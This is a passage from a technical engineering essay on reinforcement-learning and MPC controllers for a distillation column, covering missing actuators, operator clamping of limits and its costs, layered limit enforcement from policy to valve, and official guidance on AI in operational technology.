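Using two MVs also leaves less room for model error. A controller that moves only steam pushes in the right direction as long as its model has the right sign, but one that moves two MVs can push the wrong way even when all four gains have the right sign. The true gain matrix becomes singular when one gain is smaller than the model's by a fraction equal to 1 divided by its relative gain, and a bigger shortfall reverses the response to some combination of moves. The matrix becomes singular at a shortfall of about 50 per cent for reflux and steam, and 20 per cent for feed and steam. Running on steam alone for a month doesn't test the reflux gains or this margin for error.

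The month of running with steam alone may be even weaker evidence for a learned controller. An MPC controller keeps its steam model when the engineers add reflux, but a policy with two outputs is usually a newly trained network, so the behavior of its steam-only predecessor is a poor guide to how it will behave. If the engineers start with the two-output network and block its reflux output, a good policy can look bad, as the reversed steam move shows. A plant can also leave an MV out permanently, as one chiller-plant deployment did with a slow action.

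### Training a policy for missing variables

The most direct remedy is to train a separate policy for each set of available MVs. Two MVs need three policies, which is manageable, but ten would need 1,023. *Cutting Your Losses* (2019) gives the theory for switching to a policy for the remaining actuators after a failure. During training, an adversary triggers the failure in the worst possible state, so the main policy learns to avoid situations where a failure would be disastrous. On a plant, separate policies make most sense for the few MV losses that engineers expect.

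A single network can handle many combinations of available manipulated variables (MVs) if it receives a mask, an extra input for each MV that indicates whether it is available. The network should also receive the value at which a missing MV is frozen, since the right steam flow depends on whether reflux is stuck high or low. It learns to use the mask only if the mask varies during training, so engineers would combine it with random dropping, in which the simulator freezes MVs at random.

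*Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to set up such training for a policy that uses a hypernetwork, a network that generates another network's weights. Some simulated flights are normal, some have one control surface stuck throughout, and in others a surface sticks at a random moment. The stuck positions are limited to 0, ±0.25 and ±0.5 because more extreme ones could make the flight path impossible to follow. The column needs a similar limit. If the simulator freezes the reflux at a value where no steam flow can keep both products acceptable, the designers must first decide which product the policy should sacrifice.

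An on-off mask can't represent an actuator that gradually loses output. *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Curriculum Dynamics Randomization for Fault-Tolerant Robot Control* (2021) trains a policy for a simulated walking robot in which a joint can deliver anywhere from all to none of its normal output. The failures become progressively harder or easier during training. With a conventionally trained policy, the robot fell over when one leg failed.

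A policy with memory may not need a mask. According to *CAPABLE* (2026), Pham and colleagues trained a policy that used the history of a robot arm's movements to compensate for a failed joint without being told about the failure. In a plant, the DCS already records which loops are in manual, so memory would mainly help with faults the DCS does not record, such as a sticking valve.

Random dropping during training isn't always necessary. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Aggregates of Minimalistic Robots* (2022) removed up to 75 per cent of the robots in simulated groups during testing. Methods that train a policy directly held up better than those that learn to score actions, and were resilient even when trained without failures. This result may not carry over to process control, because robots in a group can often replace one another but steam can't replace reflux.

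With learned scores, the computer can do something close to MPC's recalculation. It can fix the reflux at its present value and search for the steam setpoint with the best score, instead of reading one action from a policy network. But such scores are normally learned on the assumption that the controller can use every MV from the next interval on. If the reflux stays frozen for a whole shift, the scores will be too optimistic and the chosen steam setpoint may be wrong.

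### How policies fared without such training

In *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024), a policy was tested in simulation on failures it had not trained for. It kept sending commands to a disabled robot joint and scored below 400. Resetting the network to random weights, with no further training, raised the score to 738 for a restricted ankle and 727 for a severed limb. With milder damage that left the important joints usable, the trained policy scored as much as 5,643. For a second training algorithm, whose policies act almost without randomness, resetting the network lowered scores to below −300.

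The more encouraging test comes from a particle accelerator. In *Learning to Do or Learning While Doing*, Kaiser, Eichler and colleagues (2023) trained a policy to adjust five magnets until an electron beam had the desired position and size. They then simulated a power failure that set one focusing magnet to zero. They compared the policy with Bayesian optimisation, a search method that builds a statistical model of the results as it goes. The table gives the mean remaining error in micrometres.

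| Method | All magnets working | One failed before the start | One failed partway through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 16 | 40 | 16 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 73 | 45 | 50 |

After the mid-run failure, the policy quickly strengthened another focusing magnet and used a steering magnet to correct the beam's position. The search method improved because it had one fewer magnet to explore. When the magnet was out of service from the start, Kaiser and colleagues describe the policy's result as almost as good as normal, but its error was two and a half times as large.

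The degrees of freedom help explain why the policy still worked after a magnet failed. The beam has four CVs, its horizontal and vertical position and size, and the failure left four of the five magnets to control them. Freezing the column's reflux, by contrast, leaves only one MV for two CVs. The policy also received the failed magnet's true setting and requested changes relative to the present settings, so a magnet setting of zero was probably similar to one it had encountered in training.

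In the later version of the study, *Reinforcement learning-trained optimisers and Bayesian optimisation for online particle accelerator tuning* (2024), Kaiser, Xu and colleagues do not repeat the test on the real accelerator, and they leave the failed magnet out of their results. They found the policy robust to small changes in the magnet layout, but warn that such policies may not transfer well even when the change is slight.

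## How operators narrow the limits and what it costs

Operator clamping is when operators narrow an MV's limits so far that they effectively remove it from the controller without switching it off. If an operator sets the limits on the steam setpoint to 19.9 and 20.1 t/h, the controller still runs every minute and its status still reads "on", but it can barely adjust the steam. Clamping differs from the narrow ranges that engineers choose at start-up and intend to widen, because it builds up later, one limit at a time, and often nobody has a plan to reverse it.

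### A cracker with no freedom left

In *Switching off*, an article for The Chemical Engineer, Boder describes a visit to a refinery's catalytic cracker, the unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products such as petrol. Predictive controllers ran the reactor, the regenerator and several distillation columns, all under one optimiser, which had been off for quite a while. Boder found that the operators had gradually narrowed the limits on most of the flows, temperatures and pressures that the controllers could move, and on many of the controlled variables as well. Nearly everything was at a limit, so the optimiser had nothing left to optimise. The operators had in effect gone back to choosing the setpoints themselves.

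Boder's account is one consultant's recollection, with no date and no figure for the lost profit. But he calls clamping the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers, in petrochemical plants as well as refineries. David Shook of the software company Matrikon also writes, in *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006), that limits are commonly "pinched in" until a controller delivers little benefit.

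Operators sometimes have a sensible reason to tighten a limit. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, by Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, cites earlier work on operators who do so because an instrument has failed or local conditions are unusual. Conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people have forgotten the limit.

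### Why the profit is at a limit

Operators running a plant by hand keep a margin between the process and its limits in case something changes unexpectedly. Kern (2020), in *Understanding multi-variable control (and industry’s missing advance process control metric)*, describes this margin as an economic penalty that an automatic controller can reduce because it responds sooner. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications*, moving the process closer to its limits is normally the main source of value from advanced process control (APC), the industry's name for MPC and similar methods.

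Suppose steam costs €30 a tonne and the example column runs 8,000 hours a year. At 20.0 t/h of steam, the tray is 10 °C hotter than the bottom product needs. Each t/h raises the tray temperature by 4 °C, so the controller could cut the steam by 2.5 t/h, to 17.5 t/h, before the product went out of specification. The table shows the savings under four steam ranges, with the controller on the whole time.

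| Steam range, t/h | Steam flow reached, t/h | Saving per hour | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.0 to 24.0 | 17.5 | €75 | €600,000 |
| 19.0 to 21.0 | 19.0 | €30 | €240,000 |
| 19.8 to 20.2 | 19.8 | €6 | €48,000 |
| 17.0 to 18.0 | 17.5 | €75 | €600,000 |

The last range is half as wide as the second and loses nothing, because it contains the point where the product specification stops the controller. That point moves, though. If a change in the feed raises the steam requirement to 18.5 t/h, a controller that can't go above 18.0 t/h will make product that fails the specification.

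Operators can also clamp a CV. Suppose the steam range stays wide, but an operator raises the tray's lower temperature limit by 6 °C. The steam then settles at 19.0 t/h, and the saving falls to €30 an hour, as it did with the second range.

### A clamp on one variable moves another

With several MVs, a clamp can lose money as well as forgo a saving. The steady-state calculation in a commercial controller is usually a linear programme, which finds the most profitable combination of values within the limits. That combination lies at a corner where several limits meet. Elnawawi and colleagues show that one badly placed limit can shift the answer to a different corner and even reverse the direction an MV moves. The controller may then cut the feed or use more steam, and neither move looks connected to the clamped variable.

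In the two-product column model from the previous section, suppose both products are exactly at their purity limits and the controller can also move the feed. A disturbance then adds 0.1 percentage points of the lighter component to the bottom product. If the steam is free to move, the controller adds 0.010 of steam and 0.015 of reflux and leaves the feed unchanged. If an operator has capped the steam at its present value, the smallest sufficient correction adds 0.010 of reflux and cuts the feed by 0.034, which reduces the plant's production.

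Something similar happened on the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby refinery in Canada, although Elnawawi and colleagues don't say that an operator's clamp caused it. During an upset, the controller had to keep the pressure difference across a valve above a safe minimum. The MV it normally used for this was already at its upper limit, so the optimiser used the next cheapest one, the reactor's outlet temperature, and lowered it repeatedly over about 14 hours. Anyone watching only the temperature would have thought the controller was erratic, and might well have clamped the temperature.

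### Why "percentage of time on" misses the loss

Plants often judge an advanced controller by its service factor, the percentage of time it is switched on. In a 2012 lecture, the Norwegian oil company Statoil listed a service factor of at least 99 per cent among the steps of an MPC project, just before "Benefit evaluation?"

On the column, a controller that has the full range but is off for a fifth of the year saves €480,000. One that is never off but can't go below 19.8 t/h saves €48,000, even though its uptime is higher. Drawing on experience at Shell, Kozub (2002) notes in *Controller Performance Monitoring and Diagnosis* that some plants average the uptimes of the individual variables, while others count only whether the controller is on, no matter how many of its manipulated and controlled variables are inactive.

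Kozub's alternative is a pair of charts showing the share of the time that each MV is free to move and that each CV is at a limit. A clamped MV appears on the first chart as almost never free. In two weeks of routine data from a controller with 10 MVs and 18 CVs, only four or five MVs were free for much of the time. This needn't be a fault, since a controller holding five CVs at limits normally needs only five free MVs and leaves the rest at their own limits. A fall in the number of free MVs since commissioning is more informative than the number itself.

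Counting free MVs also misses clamped CVs. When the operator raised the tray's temperature limit by 6 °C, the steam remained free all year because the controller kept moving it to hold the tray at the wrong temperature. To catch this, the plant has to store the engineers' original limits next to the current ones and record how long each variable spends at a limit an operator has tightened.

Engineers can then find what the clamps cost by running the steady-state calculation with each set of limits and comparing the profits. The same calculation gives the value of relaxing each limit slightly, known as its shadow price. On the column, this is €30 an hour for each t/h on the steam limit, or €7.50 an hour for each degree on the tray limit, until the product specification becomes the active limit. Godoy, Ferramosca and González (2017), in *Economic performance assessment and monitoring in LP-DMC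 type controller applications*, take a related approach. They compare a controller with the solution of a separate benchmark optimisation, and they tested their three indicators on two case studies. All such prices depend on the model, so a plant whose operators distrust it has reason to doubt the prices as well.

Kern proposes a cruder measure that needs no model: counting how often operators change setpoints, outputs or modes by hand, and listing the 25 loops that need the most attention. If the count includes changes to MV limits, it should show when operators are steering the process by moving both limits together. It won't reveal a clamp that someone set months ago and nobody has changed since.

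### What the operators may know

Any estimate of what a clamp costs depends on the engineers' limits being right, and they may not be. Boder's first explanation for why operators turn controllers off is that an important constraint is missing, either from the start or because the plant has changed. Suppose the pump that removes the column's bottom product can't cope with the extra liquid when steam falls below 18.5 t/h, and the controller's limits don't account for this. An operator who sets the lower steam limit to 18.5 has corrected the design. The expected saving falls from €75 to €45 an hour, but the plant could never have achieved the other €30.

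Refinery operators sometimes enter misleading values into a controller on purpose, and are right to do so. *Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003), which draws on observations of operators at more than five refineries, describes a cracker that lost half its combustion air. The reactor temperature dropped, and the temperature loop, which had no information about the air, would have added hot catalyst and made things worse. The official procedure was to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint so that the loop would not add catalyst. That was a basic loop, but an operator can use a range limit on an advanced controller in the same way, to make up for information its model lacks.

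Operators also have good reason to narrow the limits when the controller's model is wrong. Darby and colleagues warn that model errors can lead the optimiser to exploit degrees of freedom that don't exist, or to make large moves for very small gains. Boder adds that a model that was right at commissioning may have become wrong as the feed rate changed. An operator who has watched a controller swing the reflux for no visible benefit may want a tighter limit on it, even without knowing the mathematical cause.

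Operators also narrow the limits because they remember past upsets. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) describes plants that disabled advanced control after people unfairly blamed it for an incident. Even then, the operators' caution can still be reasonable. Krebsbach and Musliner point out that an optimising controller pushes a plant into the corners of its permitted region. When one of the controller's assumptions fails, the plant has little room before conditions deteriorate, and the operators usually switch the controller off and deal with the result by hand. The margin that costs €45 an hour on an ordinary day gives them more time to respond when this happens.

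Other clamps come from poor training. Boder has met operators who missed the sessions because they were on leave or normally worked outside the control room, and some who preferred to run the unit themselves. At Saudi Aramco, which has more than 100 predictive controllers, Forbes and colleagues saw clearly better use of them at sites where operators took basic MPC training and talked regularly with the engineers. They report this from experience rather than a controlled comparison, and well-run sites may be better at training and communication as well as at using the controllers.

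### Free limits or locked limits

Boder describes two policies. Under the first, which most plants follow, operators can change the MV and CV limits and take non-critical variables out of the controller. Good operators can then respond to a problem at once and think actively about where the real constraints are. Under the second, engineers lock some of the limits, and operators can change only the essential ones or switch the whole controller off. Operators can't quietly disable the controller by clamping the limits, and if they switch it off, the engineers have to deal with the cause.

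In the pump example, an operator with free limits enters 18.5 t/h and the column keeps saving €45 an hour. With locked limits, the operator switches the controller off and the saving is zero until an engineer adds the missing constraint. Free limits are worse in the case of the forgotten clamp at 19.8 t/h, because they let the plant lose €69 an hour indefinitely. Locking suits a site whose engineers respond within hours, but looks like a poor choice where a single engineer looks after a dozen controllers. It also makes uptime a more reliable measure, because an operator who is unhappy with the controller can stop it only by turning it off.

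As a compromise, operators could tighten any limit, but the change would expire after a shift or two unless somebody renewed it and gave a reason. This would remove forgotten clamps and collect the missing constraints in one place. Boder doesn't discuss this option and gives no figures for either of the other policies.

### How solid the numbers are

Shook writes in the Oil & Gas Journal that predictive controllers and optimisers are commonly delivering only half their original value within three years. Shook cites average uptimes of 86 per cent in a Shell survey and 77 per cent in a study of ethylene plants. According to the article, 25 per cent of controllers fail within months of commissioning, 40 per cent fail within about three years, 25 per cent continue to deliver reduced benefits and 10 per cent deliver increasing benefits.

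None of this is strong evidence. The article argues for monitoring software, and its author worked for a software vendor. The half-value figure comes from a 2003 conference paper, the uptimes come from a 2002 magazine article, and the four-way split has no stated source. None of the figures separates the effect of clamping from the effects of bad models, broken instruments or controllers that were off. As the column example shows, uptime isn't even a rough measure of the value plants were losing.

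Better numbers are hard to produce because companies measure different things. Kern (2005), in *Online monitoring of multivariable control utilization and benefits*, called past attempts to measure either use or benefit inadequate. Al-Hamadah and Patwardhan, in *Advanced Process Controls Across the Hydrocarbon Value Chain*, found universal economic benchmarks "virtually nonexistent" and devised their own for Saudi Aramco. Forbes and colleagues cite a survey in which 33 per cent of MPC users in Japan called responding to deteriorating performance a major problem, but this doesn't show how much the deterioration costs. Practitioners' experience and the arithmetic seem to provide good evidence that clamping is common and can remove most of a controller's value, but how much it costs the industry is unknown.

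### Clamping a learned controller

These accounts all concern predictive controllers, so applying them to learned policies is an inference. The economics are the same, because a policy that can't reach 17.5 t/h can't achieve the saving available there, however it was trained. The operators' reasons for narrowing the limits also apply, and some are probably stronger for learned policies.

When a predictive controller cuts the feed unexpectedly, an engineer can trace the cause from the software's list of variables at their limits. The engineer rearranges the gain matrix around that list, a technique called partial pivoting, to calculate how the free MVs must respond when a CV at its limit needs correcting. In the column example, this gives the feed cut of 0.034 and identifies the steam cap as the cause. Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the controller's predictions and highlighting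 the active limits to help them understand its actions. A neural policy usually provides neither predictions nor a list of active limits. Engineers can change one input at a time offline and see how the policy's request changes, but this shows only which inputs affect it.

Operators may also have fewer ways to intervene with a learned policy. An operator who wants a hotter tray can raise the CV limit in a predictive controller, and the controller will replan. If the designers built the temperature limit into a policy's training penalty and did not make it an input, the operator can only clamp the steam. The policy then keeps choosing reflux as if the steam were not clamped, unless its training covered clamped steam.

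Clamping a policy's output makes it easier to measure what the limit prevented, because engineers can read the difference from the log instead of rerunning a calculation. The policy may keep outputting 17.5 t/h while the plant receives 19.0, and the log shows the 1.5 t/h difference, worth €45 an hour if the policy's value is right. That value may be wrong, for instance because the policy's simulator had no bottom pump. If the policy outputs changes from the present setting instead of absolute values, the log shows only the next step it would have taken, not where it would have stopped.

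Locking the limits so that operators can't narrow them looks harder to justify for a learned policy than for a predictive controller, at least in the policy's early years. When operators tighten a limit, it may be the first sign that the simulator lacked something they know about. If the limits were locked, they could signal this only by switching the policy off.

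## Where limits are enforced between the policy and the valve

An operator who narrows the steam range enters the new numbers on one screen, but the plant may limit the same steam flow in half a dozen places. These limits run on different equipment, and different people can change them. Only some of the limits send any signal back to the controller when they alter its request.

### From the network's output to the steam valve

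The table follows a steam request on the example column through a typical arrangement. A particular plant may combine or omit stages.

| Stage | Who can change the limit | Failures it withstands | What comes back to the policy's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling of the policy's output | Developers | Strange inputs to the network | Nothing, since the request is already in range |
| Checks in the supervisory software | Developers; operators for some ranges | A bad policy | The altered value, if the programmers pass it on |
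| Interface to the DCS | System administrators, control engineers | A faulty supervisory program | A status code |
| Setpoint clamps in the DCS | Control engineers, sometimes operators | Faults in the supervisory computer | The setpoint in use, if engineers connect the signal |
| PID output limits | Control engineers | The same, and a wrong setpoint | Usually only the measured flow |
| Valve speed and travel | Instrument technicians | Software faults upstream | The valve position, if the valve reports it |

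A policy network often ends in a function that keeps its output z between −1 and 1, which the software converts to engineering units. If the software sets the steam request to 20 + 4z, every request falls between 16.0 and 24.0 t/h, and z = 0.75 gives a request for 23.0. The review *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a power-grid scheduling method that uses a similar function to guarantee that generator outputs stay within their limits. But scaling is a poor way to impose the first-stage range. Changing the 4 to a 1 confines requests to between 19.0 and 21.0, but it also turns a request for 20.4 into one for 20.1. Every change the policy requests from 20 shrinks to a quarter of its size, including changes near the target that a clamp would leave as they were.

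The supervisory software can then clip the request or pass it through a safety filter. A filter that relies on an approximate model can still let unacceptable requests through. In another power-grid example from the same review, a filter moved each unacceptable request to the nearest acceptable point, and the largest remaining voltage violation was about 1 per cent of the nominal voltage. According to the review, such a filter gives no hard guarantee without a fallback.

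Next, the software writes the setpoint to the DCS, often through OPC UA, a standard protocol for exchanging data between industrial computers. The OPC Foundation's *5.11.4.4 StatusCodes* lists codes for rejecting a write because the value is out of range or the user lacks permission. The foundation's *7.38.2 Common StatusCodes* adds Good_Clamped, which means the server accepted the value but clamped it. A program that checks only whether the code is good or bad will treat a clamped write as a complete success.

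The setpoint range and rate limits in the DCS's steam-flow block may not apply to setpoints from the policy. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters in Alphabetical Order* covers Fieldbus, a standard for control blocks that can run in field instruments as well as in central controllers. It says the range limits apply to setpoints that an operator enters, and to setpoints from elsewhere only if an engineer selects an option. Emerson's *FOUNDATION Fieldbus Function Blocks* does not include this option in its list of supported PID options. The NI document describes the rate limits only for automatic mode, in which the block uses a local setpoint, and not for the remote mode in which another computer supplies it. It is safest to test the block offline, in the mode the policy will use, with a setpoint that is too high and one that changes too fast.

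Some modes also bypass limits. In the remote-output mode that NI describes, the other computer sets the block's output directly, which on a valve-output block bypasses both the range and rate limits on the setpoint. Rockwell Automation's *PPID clamping, rate of change, and scaling limits* describes settings that skip the setpoint rate limit during interlocks, maintenance and overrides, and others that skip the output limits in manual. There are good reasons to allow this, such as letting an operator cut the steam quickly in an emergency, but the plant loses the protection of those limits while the mode is active.

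The PID output limits restrict the signal to the valve, not the steam flow. Suppose an engineer caps the output at 60 per cent, which normally passes 22 t/h. If the steam supply pressure falls, 60 per cent may pass only 19.5 t/h, and the flow will stay below a setpoint of 21.0 t/h even though no setpoint clamp has changed that setpoint.

The valve has a top speed and a fixed travel. It may also have a smallest useful move, because many valves stick until the signal has changed enough to free them. In a later part of the interview series *Model Predictive Control*, Darby says some MPC controllers can hold back moves smaller than this and accumulate them. But if the controller sends no move smaller than 0.15 and a clamp after it passes none larger than 0.10, the valve may never receive a move big enough to free it.

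### Range checks before and after the rate clamp

A single program that follows the clipping formula can usually apply the range and rate limits in either order. The order matters more when separate programs do the two checks, partly because a range check may refuse an out-of-range request instead of clipping it.

Suppose the policy requests 23.0 t/h every minute under the first-stage limits. If the range check comes first and refuses the request, the steam stays at 20.0. If the rate clamp comes first, it turns 23.0 into 20.1, which the range check accepts. The steam then climbs to 21.0 over ten minutes, and the check does not refuse a request until the eleventh. Clipping seems the better choice when the policy requests only somewhat more than its range allows. Refusal is better for a request of 20,000, which probably means that somebody confused kilograms with tonnes, because clipping would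 turn the mistake into a steady demand for maximum steam.

A rate clamp that limits each move from its own last output, rather than from the value finally applied, causes a different problem when a range clamp follows it. If the policy requests 23.0 for 30 minutes, the rate clamp's output reaches 23.0, but the range clamp has held the steam at 21.0 since minute ten. If the policy then requests 20.0, the rate clamp's output takes 20 minutes to fall to 21.0, and the steam doesn't start to fall until then. With the range clamp first, the steam starts falling at once.

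### Two rate clamps that disagree

Rate limits are also easy to mismatch because programs use different time units. The supervisory software on the column allows 0.1 t/h per one-minute interval. The DCS runs its block every second and, like Rockwell's, takes its rate limit in units per second, so the equivalent setting is 0.00167. If an engineer types 0.1, the DCS allows 6 t/h per minute, which gives no protection. Rounding down to 0.001 for safety allows only 0.06 t/h per minute, so the DCS clamp's output can fall behind the supervisory clamp's.

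In the next table, the policy requests 23.0 t/h until minute 10 and 20.0 after that. The middle columns show a supervisory clamp that measures each move from its own last output, and the last two columns show one that measures from the setpoint the DCS is actually using. All values are in t/h.

| Minute | Policy's request | Written, from own output | In use | Written, from value in use | In use |
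|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.0 | 20.10 | 20.00 | 20.10 | 20.00 |
| 5 | 23.0 | 20.60 | 20.30 | 20.40 | 20.30 |
| 9 | 23.0 | 21.00 | 20.54 | 20.64 | 20.54 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 20.90 | 20.60 | 20.50 | 20.60 |
| 11 | 20.0 | 20.80 | 20.66 | 20.44 | 20.54 |
| 12 | 20.0 | 20.70 | 20.72 | 20.38 | 20.48 |
| 13 | 20.0 | 20.60 | 20.70 | 20.32 | 20.42 |

In the first arrangement, the steam keeps rising for two minutes after the policy has requested less. The supervisory clamp's output is falling but is still above the setpoint in use, so the DCS block keeps ramping up towards it. By minute 13 the column is receiving 0.28 t/h more steam than in the second arrangement, enough to warm the tray by about 1.1 °C if the difference persisted. Neither clamp has malfunctioned, and each would pass a test on its own.

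### Tracking signals

The second arrangement works because the DCS returns the value in use, through a tracking or back-calculation signal. In Emerson's manual, the PID block sends the supervisory computer its setpoint "after ramping, filtering, and limiting", along with a status. Similar signals run backwards between blocks, so that each can start from the current value when somebody switches it to automatic. A conventional controller also uses the signal to stop its internal state from building up while a limit binds. A policy does not use it unless the designers supply it as an input or, as here, give it to the clamp.

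Engineers need to know which point in the chain the signal comes from. In the low-pressure example, the setpoint in use is 21.0 and the flow is 19.5, so a signal taken from the setpoint doesn't show the shortfall. NI lists an option that makes a block return its measured value instead. This value reflects everything up to the flow meter, but it also includes measurement noise. If the supervisory clamp applies its 0.1 t/h move limit from a reading that varies by 0.05 t/h, the noise can shift the setpoint by half the move limit.

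The signal from the valve may not be a measurement. Emerson explains that for on–off outputs without device feedback, the block substitutes a copy of its own output, one cycle late. This copy will match the command even if the valve has jammed. The OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes* includes a code for a value that was good when communication failed but may now be out of date. Software that reads the value but ignores the code could keep measuring moves from an old setpoint.

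### Google's two-layer check and later designs

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an early learned controller whose limits were enforced on two computers. Every five minutes, Google's cloud software took readings from thousands of sensors in a data centre. Neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use, and the software discarded low-confidence actions. It checked the chosen actions against constraints written by the data centre's operators. The local control system then checked them against its own constraints before carrying them out. If the AI system violated a constraint, control passed automatically to a neutral state, and conventional rules were available as a backup.

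Google also kept the controller to a narrower operating range at first, accepting smaller energy savings, and planned to widen the range later. The account is a company announcement and does not explain whether the local system clipped a bad action or refused it, or how often either check acted. If the same people wrote both lists, the lists are less independent than the two computers, because a hazard those people overlooked would be missing from both.

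DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane published far more detail about a later system, which ran the chillers at two sites (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*). The software generated up to 100,000 candidate actions every five minutes, each within an allowed step size of the previous action. It removed those that broke any of 59 constraints on actions, and those likely to break any of 24 constraints on measurements, with a margin for uncertainty in the prediction. The building management system then ran its own safety checks and could modify the chosen action before passing it to the equipment.

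*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the agent handed control back to the existing rules when it found no safe action. This was a real possibility. In some intervals the constraints conflicted and left no candidates at all. Luo and colleagues also found several times that the conventional rules had taken actions that the learned controller's constraints ruled out, and they worked with Trane to relax them. (The survey does not count the 2018 system as confirmed RL. Luo and colleagues describe their own RL algorithm as similar to it.)

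In that design, the building system's checks are part of the environment the controller learns from. If the building system regularly reduces a request, the training data show the effect of the reduced action. The controller can adapt to this without receiving the applied value, but what it has learned depends on the checks staying the same. Luo and colleagues report that engineers made several changes during the live experiment to the program that turned the agent's actions into equipment commands.

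In the heating network described in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, the outer limit applies to a process temperature instead of the policy's action. The policy sends supervisory commands to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, which still runs the pumps, valves and temperature loops. If the temperature in the middle of a storage tank leaves a set band, 45 to 85 °C during production, the PLC switches back to the conventional control rules. It returns control to the policy when the temperature is back in the band.

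Such a fallback can catch hazards that checks on individual actions would miss, but it acts only after the process has drifted. It also does little to improve mediocre control within the band. During three days on the real system, operation was stable, but the supply temperature fell short by an average of 3.5 °C under the policy, compared with 1.1 °C under the conventional rules. In simulation, the policy had performed slightly better than the rules.

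### Bugs, bad updates and intruders

When limits are built into the policy's software, the software can choose the best permitted action instead of having its choice clipped afterward. It can also handle constraints that involve many variables at once, whereas a DCS clamp typically works on one signal. The argument for a second, independent set of limits is that the software can fail, and its own limits may fail with it.

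The simplest failure is a crash of the supervisory computer. If it stops at a setpoint of 20.8 t/h, neither a range clamp nor a rate clamp acts, because the value is in range and isn't changing. A timeout in the DCS helps here. In the blocks that NI describes, a block switches to another mode, such as manual or automatic with a local setpoint, when its remote setpoint goes too long without an update. Engineers can also prevent the block from returning to remote control by itself. A program that has lost its sensor data but keeps rewriting 20.8 would defeat the timeout, unless the DCS also checks that the program is working from fresh data.

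Updates are a subtler threat, because one installation can replace both the policy and its limits. If a new version runs every ten seconds instead of every minute and the limit stays at 0.1 t/h per interval, the permitted rate rises from 0.1 to 0.6 t/h per minute. A DCS clamp in units per second would still hold the old rate. It makes sense to set the DCS limits slightly wider than those in the software, say 18.8 to 21.2 t/h. The DCS range clamp should then never bind in normal operation, so if it does, the engineers know something upstream has failed.

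An intruder who controls the supervisory computer can rewrite the limits stored there, so only limits that the computer cannot change will constrain the intruder. Separate hardware is not enough if the policy's account has permission to change the DCS limits or select the remote-output mode. NI describes a field that excludes modes from use and a lock that requires a physical switch on the device and, once set, prevents anyone from changing the configuration over the network. Even with these protections, the intruder can move the steam anywhere between the limits as fast as the rate clamp allows.

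Intruders can also attack the control equipment directly. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the devices should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with non-operational systems. A clamp in such a device would offer little independent protection. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, an industry report published by the OT Cyber Coalition in November 2026, warns that attackers now use AI to target industrial controllers too quickly for traditional defences to keep up.

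Location is only a rough guide to how independent a limit is of the policy. According to the textbook page *FF Function Blocks*, a PID block can run in the flow transmitter or in the valve's positioner, away from the supervisory computer. Yokogawa's new control system, by contrast, reportedly runs the policy in the same field station as the PID loops. That removes a network link that could fail, but a hardware fault in the station could disable both the policy and the clamp.

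### Official guidance

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its Australian counterpart, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance advises operators to limit how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI does act directly, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds or readings from alternative sensors to trigger human intervention.

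CISA recommends setting safe operating bounds for devices and thresholds at which the plant reverts to a system without AI. Every process that uses AI should have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control, and the site's safety procedures should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. Operators should log the AI's inputs and outputs. CISA also says that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

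This supports the layered designs in general terms but leaves most of the details open. It gives no figures for ranges or rates and no advice on the order of clamps, and it does not require the limits to run on separate hardware from the AI. The closest it comes to independence is favouring networks that push data out to the AI system without giving that system permanent access to the plant. That arrangement suits software that only advises, but a cloud-hosted policy that writes a new steam setpoint every minute needs a connection back into the plant. A plant following the advice would therefore probably run the policy inside its own control network.

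The guidance is voluntary. Greig reports that in October 2026 an industry coalition asked CISA for binding baseline security rules, but only for OT owned by US federal agencies.

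## Integrity windows, alarms and trips as the outer bounds

A clamp limits what a controller sends to the plant, such as a steam setpoint. Damage to equipment depends on the temperature, pressure or composition inside it, and the setpoint is only one influence on those. A controller can obey every clamp and still help push these conditions too far, so plants also set limits on the conditions themselves.

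On the example column, the normal tray temperature is the temperature when the steam is at 20.0 t/h and nothing is disturbing the process. Suppose an alarm sounds at 8 °C above normal. Under the first-stage limits, the controller can add 1.0 t/h of steam, which warms the tray by 4 °C. If it does, and a change in the feed warms the tray by another 5 °C, the tray ends up 9 °C above normal. The alarm sounds even though the steam stayed within its range and never moved by more than 0.1 t/h in a minute.

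### From the steam range to the design limit

The table gives a possible set of bounds for the column, from the inside out. Temperatures are in degrees above normal.

| Bound | Value | What happens beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Controller's steam range | 19.0 to 21.0 t/h | The clamp holds the setpoint at the end of the range |
| Standard integrity window | 5 °C | Damage builds up over weeks or months |
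| Alarm | 8 °C | An operator has to act |
| Critical integrity window | 11 °C | Damage follows within hours or days |
| Trip | 14 °C | The safety system shuts off the steam |
| Design limit | 25 °C | The equipment may fail |

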